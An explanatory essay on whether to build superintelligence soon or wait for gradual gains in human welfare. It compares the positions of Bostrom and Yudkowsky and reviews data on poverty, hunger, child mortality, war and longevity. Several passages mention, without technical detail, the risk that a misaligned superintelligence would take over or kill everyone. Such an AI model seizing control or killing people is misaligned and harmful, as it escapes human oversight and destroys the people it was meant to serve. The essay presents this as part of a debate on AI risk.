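# Whether to build superintelligence now or rely on gradual improvement in human welfare

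## The choice and the terms used to argue about it

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, from medical research to engineering and political strategy. Nobody has built one, though several companies are trying. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across nearly all such work, is a step on the way. Some writers do not separate the two. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), does not define either term precisely because its argument does not depend on where the line falls.

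People who want superintelligence hope it would cure diseases, reverse ageing and end poverty. Those who fear it point out that nobody yet knows how to make a system smarter than its makers reliably pursue the aims they intended (the alignment problem), and that a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone. The alternative to building it soon is gradual improvement, which means continued progress in health, income and safety through known methods, ordinary science and narrow AI. Narrow AI handles a bounded task, such as designing drugs, and does not act on its own across many fields.

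The choice may come soon. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows the work. By that they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human team in the world and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Their forecast relies on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR measured only the automation of AI research, and that expertise in everything else may require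 data that faster AI research does not supply. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause, that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many others remain sceptical. AI systems keep achieving things that few people expected so soon. In November an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Bauschard (2026) discusses the announcement in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* alongside other events of the same week, including a historian's use of the model GPT-6 Astra to name the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808 in 22 minutes.

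### The two positions

The case for relying on steady progress starts with what it has already achieved. Vaccines, better crops, clean water, trade and schooling have greatly reduced poverty, hunger and violence without superintelligence, and none of them put the whole species at risk. More progress of this kind is possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Nate Soares, says that researchers have only begun to tap gene therapy and cancer vaccines, and that narrow AI can speed them up. Much of the remaining poverty comes from how people distribute what they already know how to produce, and fixing that hardly requires a smarter machine. Societies can withdraw a bad drug or repeal a bad law, but nobody would survive a failed launch of superintelligence to learn from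 it. People with a slow and fairly reliable route to most of what they want therefore have little reason to risk everything on a fast one.

The opposing case starts from background mortality, the deaths that occur anyway while nobody builds a superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Gradual progress has postponed death but not abolished it, and nearly everyone now alive is on course to die within decades, the old and the gravely ill much sooner. Bostrom replies to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He adds that humanity is also at risk without superintelligence, since other powerful technologies are coming, and that an aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and engineered plagues. On this argument, waiting also has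 victims, and people who would otherwise certainly die may reasonably accept a large risk if the fast route gives them a fair chance of very long and healthy lives.

### Russian roulette and risky surgery

Each side has a favourite comparison. Hunt and Yampolskiy wrote in 2023 that building superintelligence is riskier than Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, a player has about a 17% chance of dying at the first pull of the trigger. Playing is mad less because of the 17% than because the player is healthy and could put the gun down and live an ordinary lifespan. The comparison therefore assumes that people would lose nothing by choosing not to build superintelligence.

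Bostrom rejects this and compares the choice to one facing a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without bypass surgery, the patient can expect to live some months, with a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack that adds up over time. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death but offers many healthy years if it succeeds. The patient is already dying and the operation is the only cure in sight, so refusing it only delays death.

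Whether and when to launch superintelligence depends partly on the risk of dying while waiting and the risk that the launch itself kills people. The risk of dying while waiting is expressed as a hazard rate, which is the chance per year or other unit of time that an event such as death happens, given that it has not happened yet. A healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has a hazard rate of roughly 0.07% a year. If that rate never rose with age, the average remaining life would be 1 divided by 0.0007, or about 1,400 years, the life expectancy Bostrom assumes after a successful launch. The risk from the launch is expressed as the catastrophe probability, which is the chance that launching a superintelligence kills everyone. This is lower than the chance of misalignment if some misaligned systems would leave people alive.

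The patient will also care what the extra years are like. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life weighted by how good it is. In a study that Bostrom cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, which amounts to rating a year of their present lives at eleven-twelfths of a QALY or better. Patients also differ in how impatient they are. This can be expressed as a discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits count for less than earlier ones. At 3%, a year of life 23 years ahead counts for about half as much as the present one. Bostrom uses the discount rate for impatience alone and accounts for the chance of dying in the meantime in the hazard rate, to avoid counting it twice.

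The surgical comparison makes haste look more attractive than Bostrom's own figures do. His heart patient has months to live, while he puts the average remaining life of people now alive at about 40 years. A patient with 40 years left has good reason to consider waiting if the surgeon is getting better at the operation. He grants that the young can wait longer than the old. The comparison also depends on the surgeon sometimes succeeding. Yudkowsky thinks that with present knowledge the operation would kill more or less every patient. He writes that delay would lead to more deaths, except that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people." He prefers a third comparison, to someone who feels unwell at high altitude and proposes to cure it by jumping off a cliff when there are paths down the mountain.

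Whether building superintelligence is more like risky surgery or Russian roulette depends partly on who the patient is. If each living person is a patient, nearly all of them are dying and the comparison to surgery fits. If the patient is humanity, which replaces its dead and might go on doing so for a very long time, its condition looks much better and roulette is the closer comparison. This difference reflects a dispute in ethics. The person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, so if everyone died tonight, the loss would be the remaining lives of some eight billion people. The impersonal view also counts the lives of people who might come to exist, so the loss would include all the generations that would have followed. Someone who takes the impersonal view worries most about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent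 loss of humanity's prospects. Even on that view, roulette is an imperfect comparison, because humanity would still face existential risk from other sources if it didn't build superintelligence.

### Four options

In its short form, each comparison allows only a yes-or-no decision, about pulling the trigger in one and operating in the other. Real patients have more options than that, and so does the world in deciding about superintelligence.

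1. Launch as soon as possible, at whatever risk the system carries when it first becomes available.

2. Launch after a delay, and use the time to lower the risk. The delay can take the form of a pause, which halts the development of stronger AI for a time, or of pacing, which slows it without halting it.

3. Never launch.

4. Pursue the same benefits by slower means, such as biomedical research and narrow AI.

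"Launch" is a simplification, since companies may release increasingly strong systems without any single decisive day. Bostrom keeps the word because assuming a single date makes the trade-off easier to see.

People who frame the decision as "now or never" leave out delay and slower means, and this changes the answer. If the only alternative to an immediate launch is a permanent ban, the launch only has to be better than a future in which everyone now alive dies on roughly the present schedule. A very dangerous launch can meet that standard, but it may still be a bad choice if waiting five years would halve the danger. Bostrom begins with the two-way comparison, then asks instead when to launch, treating delay as a variable.

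Yudkowsky calls "now or never" a false dichotomy. He says the choice is either to rush ahead and kill everyone or to take the time to do the job properly. But this is also a two-way choice, and by framing it this way he assumes that an early launch would end in disaster. The likelihood of such a disaster is his main disagreement with Bostrom.

Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky and Soares want to forgo superintelligence forever, which Yudkowsky and Soares would consider a great tragedy. They disagree about how long to delay it and at what stage. Bostrom tentatively advises moving quickly to AGI and then being ready to pause before full deployment, for months or a few years in many of the cases he models. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban with no end date, and Bostrom reads them as expecting to build superintelligence only after a very long wait. In practice, such a delay could become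 permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer balking at cold water, with people thinking "not today" each time the launch date arrives and setting another.

People can pursue the benefits of superintelligence by slower means under either a delay or a permanent ban, and the better those means work, the less people lose by waiting. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that medicine, without AGI, will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. They might then sensibly delay the launch by 50 years, because those 50 years would carry no more risk of death than ten years do now. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still decades away. Yudkowsky has more faith in slower means. He also suggests preserving the brains of people who die now until medicine can restore them, which Bostrom's paper does not discuss. Nobody has yet revived anyone this way,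 so preservation is also a gamble, but the risk falls only on the person who chooses it.

### How the argument developed

Yudkowsky once took the other side of this debate. *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a short announcement of two new web pages, offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" By the Singularity he meant the creation of minds smarter than human ones. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set 2010 as the target date and called 2005 preferable. He expected that nanotechnology, the engineering of molecular-scale machines, would soon give people weapons able to wipe out humanity, and he wanted AI to be developed before that happened.

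Yudkowsky also had dying people in mind, as he recalls in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, and he had grown up distrusting official caution. *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quotes an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year but causes 20,000 to 120,000 by holding back medicines that work. This is the argument from background mortality on a smaller scale, because delay has many victims whom nobody sees.

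In December 1998 Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued the point by email, each taking roughly the position the other would later hold. Bostrom said that a superintelligent mind might not be moral, and that it would be wise to take as many precautions before launch as time allowed. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that delay could be more or less harmful depending on the circumstances, but never beneficial. He likened the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, and he wanted an AI that would seek out the correct moral answers for itself.

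The young Yudkowsky's case for speed rested mostly on that last hope. He assumed that any mind clever enough to work out what is right would be bound to do it, so a superintelligence could hardly go wrong. He gave this up in late 2002. He writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that when he looked back at his 1997 designs, he saw that the risk he had argued for tolerating would have killed him, and that the only safe rule would have been not to proceed until he knew it was safe. He could reverse his position without caring any less about the dying, because he had changed his mind about the probability of catastrophe, and building superintelligence sooner saves nobody if catastrophe is close to certain.

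In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom mostly took the impersonal view, and on that view he judged that faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad. He noted briefly that the person-affecting view favours speed. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, explains that this is because people now alive are likely to die within a century and advanced technology might save them. But the notes add that once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life by some other technology, people who hold the person-affecting view should fear existential risk again, because they then have long lives of their own to lose.

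That passage remained an aside for twelve years. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that even a very long delay can be justified if it lowers existential risk and future generations count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he examined the person-affecting side with quantitative models that weigh the deaths during a delay against the resulting gain in safety. He leaves the impersonal view to later work and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

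## Measure how fast welfare is already improving

The case for waiting depends on welfare improving fast enough without superintelligence. Poverty, hunger, child mortality and violence have all fallen greatly over the long run, but since about 2015 most of these improvements have slowed, and deaths in war have risen.

### Poverty and hunger

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day, adjusted for what a dollar buys in each country. About 60% of the world's population lived below that line in 1950 and about 10% in 2025, according to the Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. The best evidence comes from household surveys, which many countries do not run every year. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, warns that the early figures are extrapolated from economic growth and very uncertain. Older poverty figures also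 do not match newer ones because the Bank changed both the line and its income estimates in June 2025, according to Our World in Data.

The data are better for the period since 1990. The World Bank's *Poverty* overview reports around 2.3 billion extremely poor people in 1990, more than 40% of humanity, and 811 million in 2026. The extreme poverty rate fell by an average of nearly one percentage point a year.

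Most of that fall happened before 2015. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* (2026) reports that the rate is now only three points lower than it was then, and the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) finds no change since 2019. If the pace of 2000 to 2013 had continued, 243 million fewer people would be poor today. The Bank's newest series shows the rate falling slightly, from 10.1% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2026, but the 2026 figure comes from growth forecasts, not surveys. When the World Bank (2026) revised the series in September, its estimate for 2024 changed by 0.3 points, as much as the projected fall.

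Progress has stalled partly because the countries that improved fastest have little extreme poverty left to reduce. China had about a billion extremely poor people in 1990 and almost none by 2015, so it can add little more to the global fall. Mahler finds that more than half of those who remain poor live in countries where extreme poverty has risen over the past ten years. Of the 43 countries not on course to cut their rate to 10% by 2050, 33 suffer from conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption.

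People in extreme poverty today are hardly better off than people in extreme poverty a generation ago. On average they consumed $1.80 a day in 1990 and $1.95 in 2026, while the world average rose from $13 to $22, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the stagnation, because anyone who rises above $3.00 a day leaves the group and no longer counts toward its average.

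Hunger has followed a similar course. Carbon Brief's *UN report* (2025) explains that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has tracked undernourishment, the share of people who regularly get too little food, since 1975. The FAO calculates it from national food supplies and estimates of how unevenly people share them. Around 1970, roughly a third of people in developing countries were undernourished. The world figure fell from about 12% in 2005 to about 7.5% in 2019, then rose sharply during the pandemic. The 2026 edition of the UN's *State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World* puts it at 7.8% for 2025, or some 645 million people, down from 8.6% in 2022, UN News (2026) reports.

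That is a fall of a little over a quarter of a point a year, and at that pace hunger would end in the 2050s. But so far the world has only been reversing an earlier rise, and the 2025 share is no lower than in the late 2010s. For the first time, Africa has more hungry people than any other region, at 309 million. A broader measure, based on asking people whether they have had trouble getting enough food, has also improved. The share with moderate or severe food insecurity fell from 28.7% in 2020 to 25.8% in 2025, according to IISD (2026), a research institute.

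### Child mortality and life expectancy

For most of history, about half of all children died before they grew up, as Roser writes in *The world is awful. The world is much better. The world can be much better*. In 2024, 37.4 of every 1,000 newborns died before the age of five, according to the WHO's *Child mortality (under 5 years)* (2026). That rate is about 60% below the 1990 level, but it still means 4.9 million deaths a year. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) finds that the rate fell by 3.9% a year between 2000 and 2015 but has fallen by only 1.5% a year since.

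UNICEF's *Looking ahead* explains that only around 60 countries register births and deaths accurately. Most developing countries rely on surveys that ask women whether their children have survived, and UN statisticians fit a trend line to the answers. They redo the whole series each year as new surveys come in, so the WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) warns readers not to compare one year's edition with another's.

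These estimates stop at 2024, before the deepest cuts in foreign aid. Modellers at the University of Washington project that child deaths rose by just over 200,000 in 2025, to 4.8 million, which would be the first rise this century. Their figure for 2024 is 4.6 million, lower than the UN's 4.9 million, so comparing their 2025 figure with the UN's 2024 figure would wrongly suggest that deaths fell. WBHM's *For the first time this century, child deaths under age 5* quotes Brooke Nichols, a health researcher outside the project, who thinks the method is sound. The Center for Global Development's *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts* (2025) estimates from the fall in American aid spending that the cuts may have caused between 500,000 and 1,000,000 deaths.

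Both results come from models, and nobody has counted these deaths. The Center for Global Development's *We Don't Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* (2026) calls for representative data from the places where aid agencies work, since the true toll is hard to know without it. It is easier to believe that the cuts caused deaths than that the models have the number right. Aid paid for vaccines, malaria treatment and food for starving children, so it would be surprising if taking that money away killed nobody.

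Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years a newborn would live if death rates at every age stayed at that year's levels. In the UN Population Division's 2024 estimates, it rose from about 46 years in 1950 to 73.3 in 2024, or more than four months per calendar year. Covid-19 cut it from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 in 2021. It has since recovered, but the net gain from 2019 to 2024 was only about eight months. Much of the rise since 1950 came from fewer deaths among infants and children, so it is a poor guide to how much longer old people will live.

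### War and homicide

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research group in Sweden, counts people killed in organised violence. The writer Dror Poleg explains that its total covers wars that involve a state, fighting between other armed groups and deliberate attacks on civilians. Its estimates are conservative, and they leave out people who die of hunger or disease because of a war. Since the series began in 1989, deaths have spiked enormously once, during the Rwandan genocide of 1994. They then declined for a long time before rising again and peaking at about 317,000 in 2022.

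The total rose from 187,000 in 2024 to around 244,600 in 2025, according to Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026). Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) lists 65 conflicts involving states, the most since 1946, and 13 that killed enough people to count as wars, the most since 1992. Eight of the conflicts were between states, up from two in 2023.

War is far less deadly than it was in the 1940s or 1950s, though deadlier than in the early 21st century. In a 2014 article, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the conflict researcher Andrew Mack put annual battle deaths per 100,000 people at almost 300 during the Second World War, almost 30 during the Korean War and less than 1 in the early 21st century. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, gives approximately 153,000 battle deaths for 2025, or about 1.8 per 100,000.

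Homicide kills more people than war in most years. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which compiles police and death-registration records, estimates that the global homicide rate fell from 7.4 per 100,000 people in 1993 to 5.8 in 2021, or just under 1% a year. About 458,000 people were killed in 2021. Court and coroners' records assembled by the criminologist Manuel Eisner suggest a much larger fall in western Europe, from tens of killings per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages to about one today.

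### The argument from progress

The full argument from this record to a decision about superintelligence needs several more steps and goes roughly like this.

1. Poverty, hunger, early death and violence have fallen a great deal without superintelligence.

2. The methods that brought them down will go on doing so at a useful pace.

3. So waiting only delays things that people will mostly get anyway.

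4. Building superintelligence soon carries a serious risk of killing everyone.

5. Nobody should run a serious risk of losing everything in order to get good things sooner.

6. Therefore nobody should build superintelligence soon.

Pinker and Roser have probably done more than anyone to make the record of improving welfare widely known, but neither draws this conclusion. Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) argues that violence has declined over centuries because of strong states, trade and the spread of reasoning, among other causes, but that nothing guarantees a further decline. *Enlightenment Now* (2018) extends the case to health, wealth and much else, and treats AI as part of the same progress. It rejects the claim that AI is likely to kill everyone, arguing that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate and that engineers build and test AI step by step, as they do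 other technology. Pinker wrote this well before the present generation of AI systems, but anyone who relies on him for the record needs another source for the argument that superintelligence is dangerous.

Roser takes the danger more seriously. In *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* (2022), he writes that powerful AI could do great good or great harm, and that people might lose control of it. He wants many more people to work on making it go well. He does not say that the record of progress is a reason to do without powerful AI. The title of his essay on child mortality sums up his view of that record, which is that the world is still awful, is much better than it was and could get much better. He thinks people who care about progress should keep all three in mind.

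### How long it would take

The argument depends on known methods continuing to work at a useful pace, and child mortality is a good series to test this on. The UN's target for 2030 is at most 25 deaths per 1,000 births in every country. A stricter target is 5 per 1,000, roughly the present rate in Europe and Northern America, where few child deaths are caused by the infections that kill most widely elsewhere. If the rate falls by the same fraction *r* every year, it will take ln(37.4/*T*)/*r* years to fall from 37.4 in 2024 to a target *T*. At 1.5% a year, the average since 2015, reaching 5 would take ln(37.4/5)/0.015, or 134 years.

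| Yearly fall | When the world had that pace | 25 per 1,000 | 5 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 2000–2015 | 2034 | 2076 |
| 1.5% | 2015–2024 | 2051 | 2158 |
| 0.6% | 2020 | about 2090 | about 2360 |
| 0% | 2022–2024 | never | never |

The last two rows extrapolate from the past five years, when the pace of improvement was not steady. *2024 Under 5 Child Mortality* (gdea, 2026), a newsletter that works from the UN data, reports that the number of child deaths fell by 175,000 in 2019 but by only 31,000, or about 0.6%, in 2020. Since 2022 the annual total has stayed at 4.8 to 4.9 million, according to the WHO. If births are also holding steady, the mortality rate is not falling, and preventable child deaths would never end on that trend.

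A five-year period that includes a pandemic is too short to project over a century. The years from 2000 to 2015 may also be a poor guide, since the cheapest and easiest gains tend to come first. But anyone who expects gradual progress to be complete by the 2070s has to explain how the world will regain the pace it lost a decade ago.

For extreme poverty the range is even wider. If the rate keeps falling as it has since 2015, by three points every 11 years, it will reach zero in the early 2060s, but at the pace since 2019 it would never get there. The UN Statistics Division expects about 9% in 2030, slightly less than now, while the World Bank expects the rate to rise, assuming that countries grow as they did in the past decade. Mahler calculates that if every country continues on its present path, about 15% of the world will be extremely poor in 2050, over 600 million more people than today.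 The World Bank estimates that the rate would be 1.2% if every country instead matched South Korea's historical pace.

A simple projection of the world average misses the upturn because it doesn't account for where people are being born. Populations are growing by nearly 2.5% a year in countries where more than a tenth of people are extremely poor, and by 0.5% elsewhere, so the global poverty rate can rise even while the rate in every poor country falls. For example, if two countries have equal populations, and 40% of people in one and none in the other are extremely poor, their combined rate is 20%. After 25 years at those growth rates, the poorer country will have 62% of the people. Even if its own poverty rate has fallen to 35%, the combined rate will have risen to almost 22%.

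Known methods could achieve more than any of these projections. UNICEF calculates that on current trends 27.3 million children will die before the age of five between 2025 and 2030, but that only 9.9 million would die if every country had the average mortality rate of rich countries. So the world could prevent nearly two-thirds of these deaths without inventing anything. This supports the case for gradual improvement, because it means that preventing most of these deaths doesn't require more intelligence. But it also weakens that case, because governments have had vaccines, antibiotics and trained midwives for decades and still haven't got them to everyone who needs them.

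A stall makes waiting less attractive, but it doesn't follow that superintelligence is the remedy. Restoring the aid budgets would be cheaper and wouldn't risk extinction. Still, gradualists can't assume that governments will do what they could, so the fair comparison is between superintelligence and the progress people will probably make without it.

### Progress and new technology

New technology contributed to past gains in welfare without superintelligence. UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), from the UN group that produces the estimates, credits the fall in child deaths to immunisation, newborn care, better nutrition and basic health services. Gavi, an alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries, reports in its *Annual progress report 2025* (2026) that it has helped immunise 1.3 billion children and save 23 million lives. High-yielding wheat and rice did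 much to reduce hunger in Asia from the 1960s on. Poverty fell mainly because of economic growth in East and South Asia, and much of that growth came from farms and factories adopting methods invented elsewhere.

People who want superintelligence can therefore cite this record as support. They can argue that humanity got this far by adopting powerful inventions as they came along, and that refusing the most powerful one yet would abandon an approach that has worked. The existing inventions also may not be enough. If gains have slowed partly because these inventions have already delivered most of their benefits in the places able to use them, continued progress will require new ones.

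The gradualist can accept nearly all of this and still object that people survived the failures of earlier inventions and could correct them. Pinker, unlike Yudkowsky, expects the same of AI, so he sees no conflict between AI and the record. The record cannot settle their disagreement, because it contains almost no inventions that could have killed everyone. Nuclear weapons come closest. Nobody has used them in war since 1945, but how reassuring that is depends on whether large wars have really become less likely.

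### Rare, very large wars

Pasquale Cirillo, a statistician, and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, think there is no good evidence that war has declined. In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), they studied wars over the past two thousand years. War deaths have a fat tail, which means that a handful of the largest wars account for most of the deaths. With data like these, the average so far will usually be lower than the true average, because the worst possible wars are so rare that the record probably doesn't include them yet. The largest wars also come at long and irregular intervals, so several quiet decades are not unusual.

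The peace since 1945 is weak evidence by itself that the danger of a major war has fallen. Suppose, roughly, that wars killing tens of millions of people break out at random, once a century on average. The chance of going 80 years without one is then e^−0.8, or about 45%, even though the danger has stayed the same. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset analyzed wars between states more carefully and found that the present peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it was statistically distinguishable from the earlier pattern.

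Pinker answered an earlier version of Taleb's criticism by saying that *The Better Angels of Our Nature* discusses fat tails at length and never claims that a huge war has become impossible, and that much of the book is about other things, such as homicide, torture and slavery. This is a good but partial reply. A year's homicides are hundreds of thousands of mostly separate killings, so no single event can change the total very much, and a steady fall is real evidence of change. But a single event can greatly change a year's total of war deaths. In 2025, armed groups and governments killed about 76,500 civilians, more than five times the previous year's figure and the most since 1994, mainly because of the massacres after the capture of El Fasher, a city in Sudan.

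For the same reason, one or two terrible years do not prove that the long decline in war deaths is over. On this evidence, everyday violence has fallen and the risk of a catastrophic war is unknown. That weakens the gradualist's case somewhat, because the risk continues while the world waits, and Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could help prevent such wars. It is unclear whether building one would make them less likely, since a race to build it could also start a war.

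### What a good trend is worth

If life without superintelligence is getting better, people would lose more from a failed launch and gain less from a successful one, which strengthens the case for waiting. How much it does so depends on how people compare what they could gain with what they already expect to have.

Suppose someone thinks a successful launch would give them a future ten times as good as the one they expect otherwise. If they care only about the average outcome, they will accept up to a 90% chance of losing everything, because a 10% chance of a future ten times as good is worth the same as the future they already expect. If gradual progress then makes their ordinary prospects 50% better, that limit falls only to 85%. But if they think success would only double the value of their future, the same progress lowers the limit from 50% to 25%. The trend in welfare therefore matters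 a great deal to people who expect a modest gain, and hardly at all to people who expect centuries of healthy life. This may be why the two sides often disagree about how much the statistics matter.

The trend also benefits some people much more than others. Falling child mortality greatly improves a newborn's prospects in Niger but does not lengthen the life of a 70-year-old in Norway. Children under five account for about 13,000 of the roughly 170,000 deaths each day. If gradual progress prevented all of these child deaths, more than 90% of daily deaths would still occur, mostly among older people.

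## Count what waiting costs

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), which Our World in Data keeps up to date, gives a total of 63 million for 2025, in a population of around 8.2 billion.

The share of people who die each year is low because the world's population is still fairly young. If the risk of death stayed at 0.75% a year at every age, the average person would live another 133 years. Because the risk climbs steeply with age, the average is nearer 40. Fewer people would therefore die during a short delay than Bostrom's launch-date models imply, since they assume a constant risk of 1 in 40 a year.

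The death toll will probably grow even if medicine keeps improving, because many more people will be old. *Epidemiological and demographic trends and projections in global health* (Chang, Bolongaita and colleagues, 2025) reports that the world's death rate reached its lowest point ever in 2019, at 7.5 per 1,000 people. The UN projects that it will rise to 9.5 by 2050, even though death rates at any given age should keep falling.

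### Who dies, and of what

According to Chang and colleagues, the median age at death rose from 69 in 1970 to 76 in 2019 and should reach 82 by 2050. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will occur at age 80 or later, up from 17% in 1995.

The WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026) counts 61 million deaths in 2023. Coronary heart disease killed 9.5 million people, stroke 6.8 million and chronic obstructive lung disease 3.6 million. Pneumonia and similar infections killed 2.7 million, dementia 2.1 million and diabetes 2.0 million. *Public health round-up* reports that noncommunicable diseases, which people do not catch from one another, caused 74% of deaths, up from 58% in 2000. These figures are partly estimates. Only about a third of the deaths had a reported cause, according to POZ's *Global health gains face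 threat reversal*, a reprint of a WHO release.

As a first guess, known, affordable measures could prevent the other 26% of these deaths, which come from infections, childbirth, the dangers of the first weeks of life, poor nutrition and injuries. That is about 16 million deaths a year, or 43,000 a day. This guess includes some very frail people for whom pneumonia was only the last illness, and it leaves out many deaths from heart attacks and strokes that cheap blood-pressure pills and less smoking could prevent. In high-income countries, deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 18% between 2000 and 2023 and deaths from stroke by 26%, although the population aged. In lower-middle-income countries, deaths from coronary heart disease and stroke roughly doubled.

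Counting years of life is more useful than counting deaths, since a death can only be postponed. Life expectancy in 2023 was 73.2 years worldwide and 80.2 in high-income countries (Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues, 2026, *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*). Giving everyone the health of a rich country would therefore add about seven years to the average life. Chang and colleagues find that 15 conditions account for about 80% of the gap between most regions and the best-performing one, Canada and western Europe. Eight are infections or conditions of mothers and newborns. The rest include heart disease, diabetes, road injuries and illnesses due to tobacco.

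The larger gains lie beyond what rich countries have achieved. Ashwin and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group 304 diseases and injuries by the ages at which they do the most harm, then calculated the effect of eliminating each group.

| Group of diseases eliminated | Years added to global life expectancy |
|---|---|
| Infant | 3.3 |
| Early adult | 0.8 |
| Later adult | 1.2 |
| Ageing-related | 17.4 |

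Ageing-related diseases are a concern in poor countries too. A baby born today in a low-income country can expect to lose slightly more healthy life to them than to diseases of infancy. But even eliminating ageing-related diseases would raise average life expectancy only to a little over 90, because old people would still die of infections and other causes. To reach anything like the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model, medicine would have to make old bodies as resilient as young ones, and nobody knows how to do that.

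### Slow gains in old age

Life expectancy at 65 has risen much less than life expectancy at birth. A 65-year-old could expect to live 11 more years in 1950 and can expect 18 now, according to Global Issues' *How Am I Going To Die?* (2026). Chang and colleagues find that between 1970 and 2019 death rates fell by nearly 80% among children under 15 and by 32% among people aged 70 and over. In the 2010s they fell by 3.6% a year among the children and 0.8% a year among the older group. At 0.8% a year, a death rate takes about 86 years to halve.

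In 2024 the demographer Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued that radical life extension, which they defined as life expectancy continuing to rise by about 0.3 years per calendar year, is implausible this century. They studied the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, plus Hong Kong and the United States, and found that gains had slowed markedly since 1990, according to the lifespan.io article *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* They estimated that people born recently in these places have a 5.1% chance of reaching 100 if female and 1.8% if male.

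Each further year of life expectancy also requires a larger cut in death rates, because someone who survives a heart attack at 85 soon faces cancer, dementia or pneumonia. Olshansky and colleagues calculate that death rates would have to fall by 9.5% to raise men's life expectancy from 82 to 83, and by 20.3% to raise women's from 88 to 89. If death rates in these countries fell by 0.8% a year, the world's recent pace for people over 70, gaining that extra year would take about 12 years for men and 28 for women.

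*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) estimates average lifespan by year of birth, using forecasts for the years still to come. In the best-performing rich countries, average lifespan rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year between 1900 and 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, six forecasting methods give gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years, and no birth year is forecast to reach an average of 100. When the researchers tested the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, some forecasts were too low, but not by enough to explain the forecast slowdown in these countries.

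In Switzerland, more than half of the slowdown comes from ages under five, where few deaths remain to prevent, and only 5% comes from ages over 60. Progress against death in old age was already slow and still is, so the slowdown doesn't mean that medicine has become worse at helping old people.

There is also little sign that the longest-lived places have hit a fixed limit. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, compared 450 regions of Western Europe. Average yearly gains in life expectancy roughly halved between the 1990s and 2018–2019, to 55 days for men and 35 for women. But the record-holding regions, most of them in Spain, kept gaining about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. The slowdown elsewhere coincided with worse death rates between ages 55 and 74, when existing medicine can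 still do a great deal. *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts* likewise finds that the maximum length of life rose in two episodes, although it stayed the same over most of the period covered.

Ageing researchers have mostly accepted Olshansky's data but rejected the word "implausible". William Mair, interviewed in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), points out that nobody in the years studied was using a treatment meant to slow ageing, so the data cannot show whether one would work. Worms, flies and mice live longer on restricted diets and get the diseases of old age later. Aubrey de Grey, who runs a foundation devoted to defeating ageing, complains that the paper gives no grounds for ruling out a breakthrough. Steven Austad, a biologist, bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone already alive would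 reach 150, and still expects to win. Olshansky concedes in the paper that its limits "are not brick walls".

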